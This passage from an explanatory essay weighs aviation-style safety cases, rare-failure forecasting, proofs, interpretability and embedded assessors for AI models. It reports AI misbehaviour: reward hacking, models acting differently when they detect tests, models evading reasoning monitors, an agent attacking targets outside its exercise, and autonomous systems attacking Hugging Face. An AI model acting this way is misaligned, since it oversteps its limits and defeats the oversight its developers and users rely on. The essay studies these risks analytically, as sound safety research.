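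For categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The largest error for the GPT-5.4 model was much worse. It involved "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At that rate, a billion replies would include 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that did not respond as they would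 in use. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Developers also need to find misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues put the detection limit for a new kind of misbehaviour at about three replies in 100,000. At the example's 24 billion messages a week, a problem just below that limit could occur 720,000 times a week. The method therefore suits problems that aviation would call probable, not extremely improbable ones.

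### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query will produce the harmful output, even if it has not done so yet. The paper then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

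They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows by a given factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the output (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend continues:

1. The riskiest query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about −2.67, or a chance of one in 460.
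2. The riskiest in 100,000 will have an exponent of about −1.78, or a chance of one in 60.

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They tried this method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

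Across all test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

The result is useful for finding and fixing weaknesses before a large release, but it is limited evidence for a strict target. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of useful help in general. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that people do not adapt their queries after a refusal. Going from 90,000 queries to 24 billion would also extend a trend based on only ten points by a further factor of more than 250,000.

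### Estimating rare outputs from a model's activations

Other researchers examine the model's internal computations. As a neural network processes an input, it computes lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses the last of them to compute a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These scores show how close the model came to a harmful output that it didn't produce.

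*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a small language model will produce a particular rare token, which stands in for a failure. In importance sampling, the tester searches for inputs that produce the token, tests them more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects for the difference. If a type of input appears 1,000 times too often in the test, each failure on it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. In activation extrapolation, the tester fits a probability distribution to the model's scores on ordinary inputs and uses the distribution's tail to estimate how often the rare token would score highest.

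Both approaches did better than ordinary random testing, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on a search, and its estimate will be too low if the search misses some of the ways that inputs can produce the rare output.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with outputs whose probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It describes a method that splits each activation into two parts, one that makes the rare token more likely and one that contains the rest. The tester then combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations.

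The method is valid only if the two parts are independent. It first rescales the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, one might be large only when the other is extreme. If the parts are dependent, the estimate is biased. An aviation fault tree has the same weakness when two channels can fail from the same cause.

These methods can estimate probabilities as low as aviation's targets when the event is very simple, such as the model producing one chosen token. The tester has to specify the input distribution formally, and a computer can immediately check whether the output is that token. For a deployed model, nobody has a formal description of what a billion people will type, and a failure such as "gives useful help with a weapon" covers a vast number of possible texts.

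### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may detect that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before an answer, that they are probably being evaluated.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks, with another AI model imitating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 tasks (about one in 1,600) for actions at severity level 3, compared with 73 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at level 4. Even if the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are typical, this result shows only that the rate of level 4 actions is below about one in 12,000 tasks, at 99 percent confidence.

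Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that the figures are not directly comparable because several models produced the original traffic. It prefers another measure, in which an AI judge is given a real and a simulated recording and tries to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Williams and colleagues also found that replayed ChatGPT conversations prompted about as little awareness of evaluation as real ones.

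Tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving are easier for it to recognise. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

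The problem has since grown. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because the tests have probably become more misleading. That is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

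The effect of test awareness on a measured failure rate depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises 40 percent of tests at random and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure 60 percent of the true rate, a small error compared with the 21-fold miss for calculator hacking. But if it recognises 999 of every 1,000 tests that involve a chance to do serious harm, and behaves perfectly in those, they will underestimate that risk a thousandfold. The second pattern is more worrying because rare, dramatic situations are the hardest to stage convincingly. Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can't show which pattern applies, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

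A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. It often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether it would attack real targets in the same way. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs. Because revising an instruction can change a failure rate thirtyfold, the rate means little without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

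### Identical copies fail together

Airliners use redundant channels so that the aircraft stays safe if one fails. Running a second copy of an AI model provides much less protection, because both copies have the same weights and weaknesses.

The random choice of words does make copies of a model differ a little. Suppose a model fails on one message in a million. If two copies failed independently, both would fail on the same message once in a trillion messages. But if all the failures come from two difficult messages in every million, and the model fails half the time on each, both copies will fail on a quarter of the difficult messages, or once in 2 million messages overall. That is 500,000 times as often as if they failed independently.

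A different model makes a better monitor, but it may still not be independent of the model it monitors. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade conversations with its successors and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the simulation of GPT-6 Astra. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so they may also miss the same errors. Even coding agents built on different models made many of the same geometrical errors when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment.

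Identical copies of a model also fail together. If a release has a fault like calculator hacking, every user is exposed from the day they get the new model. A target set as an average per message does not distinguish between 24 unrelated failures a week for a year and 1,250 in one afternoon, although only the second could overwhelm a hospital system or a bank.

### New releases and the service record

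A large service record could partly make up for weak tests, but each new model begins a new record. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July and the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two smaller models, followed on 7 October, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November. The flagship model changed after 56 days and again 75 days later.

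If the whole example service had run on GPT-6 Astra for those 75 days, the model would have answered about 257 billion messages. If none of the replies had failed in a given way, the developer could have been 99 percent confident that the rate of that failure was below one in 56 billion. Few aircraft programs gather evidence so quickly. That limit is still about 18 times higher than a target of one failure per trillion messages, and the developer would have to collect the evidence again for the next model unless it could show that the new model was no worse.

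For common problems, some of a model's record carries over to its successor. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. But the rate for 11 categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the old rates were a starting point but could not replace new measurements.

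Safeguards can change more abruptly. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, first received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before its public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that earlier models had refused requests for help in evading biological screening even with OpenAI's external filters switched off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the filters would have blocked these requests, but the refusals of earlier models had given no sign of the problem.

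Developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can offer a new model to 1 percent of users first and restore the old one centrally if something goes wrong. Airlines had to change the software or the computer in each affected A320. A gradual release works like the bootstrapping proposed for aircraft software and would expose a frequent fault while few people were using the model. It would probably not expose a fault that appears once in 100 billion messages. In the example, 1 percent of users would send 240 million messages a week, so such a fault would take about eight years to occur.

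## Must the case for deploying an AI model rest on worst-case guarantees?

Nobody can yet prove a general-purpose AI model will behave safely on every input. If regulators required such a proof, developers would have to withdraw every model now in use. Some researchers would accept that outcome for models capable of catastrophic harm. Others think a disciplined argument from tests, records and reviews can be enough, as it is for an airliner's software.

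### The argument for proof

The case for requiring a worst-case guarantee has five premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model could cause thousands of deaths through a single failure.
2. Developers cannot show by testing that such failures are rare enough.
3. Some people will search for inputs that make the model fail, so a low failure rate in normal use gives little protection.
4. The model itself might behave well whenever it suspects a test, and do harm later.
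5. A proof covers every input in a defined set, whoever chose the input and whatever the model is trying to do.

If all five are true, ordinary evidence cannot justify deploying such a model, and its developer should wait for a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to provide worst-case guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

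Suppose an AI system controls a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's blood. In the world model, the drug settles at a concentration equal to the pumping rate divided by the volume of blood that the kidneys clear each hour. Under the specification, the concentration must stay below 8 milligrams per litre. If the kidneys clear 10 litres an hour, a maximum rate of 50 milligrams an hour keeps the concentration at 5 milligrams per litre or less. A verifier could prove that the system never exceeds that rate, whatever its inputs.

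The evidence about testing and attackers in earlier sections supports much of this argument. The premise about deception is less certain, because models recognise many tests, but that alone doesn't show that any of them would exploit the knowledge. The premise about proof is true only of what the world model and the specification describe. If one patient's kidneys clear 5 litres an hour, the permitted rate produces a toxic concentration of 10 milligrams per litre, even though the proof is still valid.

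### The argument from aviation

The opposing argument starts from the record of airliners:

1. Airliner software has rarely caused accidents, although regulators do not require a proof that it is harmless on every input.
2. Regulators rely mainly on process evidence, which people other than the developers review.
3. A safety case can present similar evidence about an AI model, for a stated use in a stated setting.
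4. The developer can restrict who uses the model and what it can reach, so the model itself does not have to be flawless.

Safety cases come from several industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since sketched safety cases for particular dangers. One sketch uses an "inability" argument, that a model lacks the skills to give serious help with a cyberattack. Another relies on "control", meaning safeguards that would stop the model from doing harm even if it tried.

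Inability arguments need no proof about every input, but they stop being true as models become more capable. OpenAI could hardly use one for cyberattacks by GPT-6 Astra, which it rated at its highest capability threshold in that field. Developers of the most capable models therefore increasingly have to argue that their controls will prevent harm or that the model will behave well, and both claims are harder to test.

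Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term without following much of the method. The argument in most of the AI literature is that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also found a published sketch of a safety case that included evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

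OpenAI has since begun to look at development as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

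The aviation record supports AI safety cases less than the argument suggests. Engineers write airliner software from requirements, for functions they understand, and assess deliberate attacks separately. Holloway's attempt to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C also showed that nobody can fully explain why its objectives are enough, so AI developers can't be sure which parts of the process to copy. Aviation regulators also don't accept informal argument for every system. EASA initially refuses machine-learned components in functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, however good the documentation.

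In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) respond to weak arguments by asking for each step to be deductive, so that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be. To be deductive, the argument "The filter blocked 99.9 percent of test attacks, so attackers will rarely get through" needs a further premise, that real attackers will do no better than the testers did. The developer then has to find evidence for that premise. The premises of a deductive step can still be false, but reviewers can see which ones are in doubt.

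In a later paper, *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods. This brings the two positions closer, because a guard may be simple enough for a worst-case guarantee, and even those who demand proof need an informal argument that the world model and the specification are right.

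### The cost of proof and the difficulty of specification

AI is weakening a common objection to demanding proof, which is that proofs about large systems would be too long and expensive. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

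Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly in a few lines. Anyone who trusts those lines and the program that checks a proof could accept the proof without reading it. Safe conduct has no comparably exact statement. A developer who wants to prove that a model never deceives its users might define deception as asserting something the model believes to be false. That requires a definition of belief in terms of the model's internal numbers, an exception for fiction, and a rule for true statements that mislead. The developer might be able to prove the claim under a narrow definition, but the proof would not cover many kinds of deception. Covering them would depend on judgements that nobody can yet write as mathematics.

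Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the specification is wrong. It may even create false confidence if developers choose a specification because they can prove that the system meets it. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, and proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

Some useful limits can be stated exactly. A developer could specify that an AI agent's programs cannot send data outside a test network, or that no payment above $100 goes through without a person's approval. If the block on outside connections were proved, it would stop the agent from attacking other companies' computers, whatever its reasons. But the proof would cover only the connections described in the world model, and the payment rule would not stop the agent from persuading someone to approve a payment.

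Worst-case guarantees are therefore most practical for the limits around a model. The safety case must then argue that those limits are enough for the intended use. That may be possible for a drug pump with a fixed maximum rate. It is harder for a chatbot that answers anyone's questions about chemistry, because the dangerous output is text and a filter would have to judge its meaning. If the developer cannot make a convincing argument about a catastrophic failure, the lack of available proofs does not justify accepting a weaker argument. EASA's policy is a precedent for keeping the system out of roles where it could cause such a failure.

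### Process evidence for a trained model

If developers cannot prove that a model is safe, they need something better than tests of the finished product. Several kinds of evidence could do some of the work that DO-178C's records do for ordinary software:

| Evidence for airliner software | Nearest counterpart for a trained model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements traced to code | Written rules for the model's behaviour, with records of the training meant to teach them | A link from each rule to particular weights |
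| Configuration control | Records of the data, code and settings behind each version | A reliable way to predict what a small change will do |
| Validation of requirements | Data controls, such as removing material on weapons | Assurance that the model cannot work out what was removed |
| Code review | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations | A complete account of what the weights do |
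| Independent verification | Audits by outside assessors | An agreed standard to audit against |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons to examine development as well as the final model. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier.

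Apollo is now trying to collect such evidence at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models subvert the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. A team of six will examine four questions:

- Does training reward subversion?
- Can evaluations provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI's own staff use the models?
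- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

The question about training is closest to process evidence. If assessors found tasks on which a model scored higher by evading a safeguard, they would have reason to expect evasion in untested situations. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because nobody can fully predict what a model will learn from training, whereas a compiler translates source code by known rules.

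The answers also depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable signs in its reasoning, evaluators may miss some subversion in both tests and internal use, so a clean record in both would be weaker evidence.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, but AISI has found that this is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), whose *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* is the research behind these findings, write that some of the properties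 that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

These tests undermine safety cases that rely on monitors, though they do not show that models are trying to escape in ordinary use, since the testers had told them to try. A developer who showed that a monitor caught 99 percent of staged attempts by last year's model would have to repeat the measurement for this year's, and should state in the safety case what catch rate would be too low to continue deployment.

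### Interpretability and code review

A reviewer who reads the elevator program from earlier sections can see that it limits every command at airspeeds above 250 knots, and can therefore predict what it will do at 263.7 knots without testing that speed. Interpretability could support similar claims about a neural network. If researchers knew how a model decides to refuse a request, they might predict its response to wording that nobody had tried. They might also find a harmful mechanism that tests had not activated.

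The comparison fails in an important way because source code determines everything a program does, apart from errors introduced by the compiler or the computer, whereas an explanation of a neural network is a simplified hypothesis. Researchers usually check such an explanation by measuring how well it predicts the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs. Suppose it accounts for 99 percent of a model's behaviour on ordinary messages. The unexplained 1 percent could include a response to one phrase that appears once in a billion messages. The measurements would be almost the same whether that response was harmless or disastrous, and an attacker who found the phrase could use it every time.

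Interpretability can find faults even if it can't show that there are none. Goodfire, a company that specialises in it, has agreed to place researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience is its own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Like code review, this work may make a model safer without providing independent evidence that the model is safe enough.

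### Proved bounds from explanations

Some researchers try to remove the uncertainty about the unexplained part by turning an explanation into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. The networks had one layer and used only attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the result.

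The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs. With ten numbers, it would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or 37 years at a billion runs a second.

An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. A program can check how much more attention the network gives one number than another for each of the 4,096 possible pairs. It can then calculate how much the rest of the network could interfere, handling whole groups of inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a proved minimum for the network's accuracy. If the explanation is poor, the minimum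 is lower but still correct.

Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

A proof of 95 percent accuracy allows 720 wrong answers among the 14,400 inputs without identifying them, so it does not guarantee a correct answer for any particular input. An attacker would look for the inputs that produce those errors. To protect against inputs chosen by an attacker, the proof would have to establish 100 percent accuracy, or at least show that the errors could not be dangerous.

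The method has not come close to working on large language models. Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. After researchers explain each part of a network, small errors with no obvious pattern remain, and a proof has to assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of which can shift the score of the wrong answer by 0.01 up or down. If their directions were random, they would typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, but in the worst case they would shift it by 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, it will almost always stay ahead, but the proof fails because it has to allow for a shift of 1.

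Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case. Like the estimates of rare outputs in the previous section, these could help predict failures in normal use, but they would no longer protect against an attacker. The networks they studied also lacked two kinds of component common in language models, and they could do little to shorten one part of the proof. Proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks cover more complex behaviour, but those networks have only five numerical inputs.

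### Assessors inside AI companies

Someone other than the developer needs to check a safety case, whether it rests on proofs or on records. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove confidential information.

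Earlier reviewers had less freedom. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication (METR, 2026).

METR's first results from Anthropic show the value and limits of access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Boeing's delegated reviewers had no comparable way to disagree publicly with their employer.

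METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing information, saying it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where its evidence was strongest.

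OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms, which allow a comparison with aviation:

| | Boeing's delegated reviewers | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR | Transluce |
| Access | That of company staff | "Employee-like" | A few models and selected records, for six weeks |
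| Who decides on approval or release | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reporting | To the FAA | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's.

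Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. The 737 MAX investigation supports Von Arx's concern. Boeing had recorded its test pilot's ten-second response in internal documents that it apparently never gave the FAA. An AI assessor who saw only selected records could miss a similar warning.

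The AI assessors are more independent than Boeing's reviewers but have less authority. Boeing's reviewers acted for an agency that could refuse the certificate. METR and Transluce can embarrass a developer, but they need its permission for access. Funding is another weak point, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for paying independent evaluators. Under the partnership, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so the evaluator will have a large commercial interest in continuing the work.

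Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would give assessors more authority. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026), meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to control. Mandatory assessments could burden small developers more than Anthropic. But if access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it when an assessor finds something serious.

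A government with the power to block training would also need criteria for deciding when to use it. FAA staff can compare a developer's records with the objectives in DO-178C, while assessors at AI companies mostly must choose their own tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, though AISI does not intend to make them mandatory.
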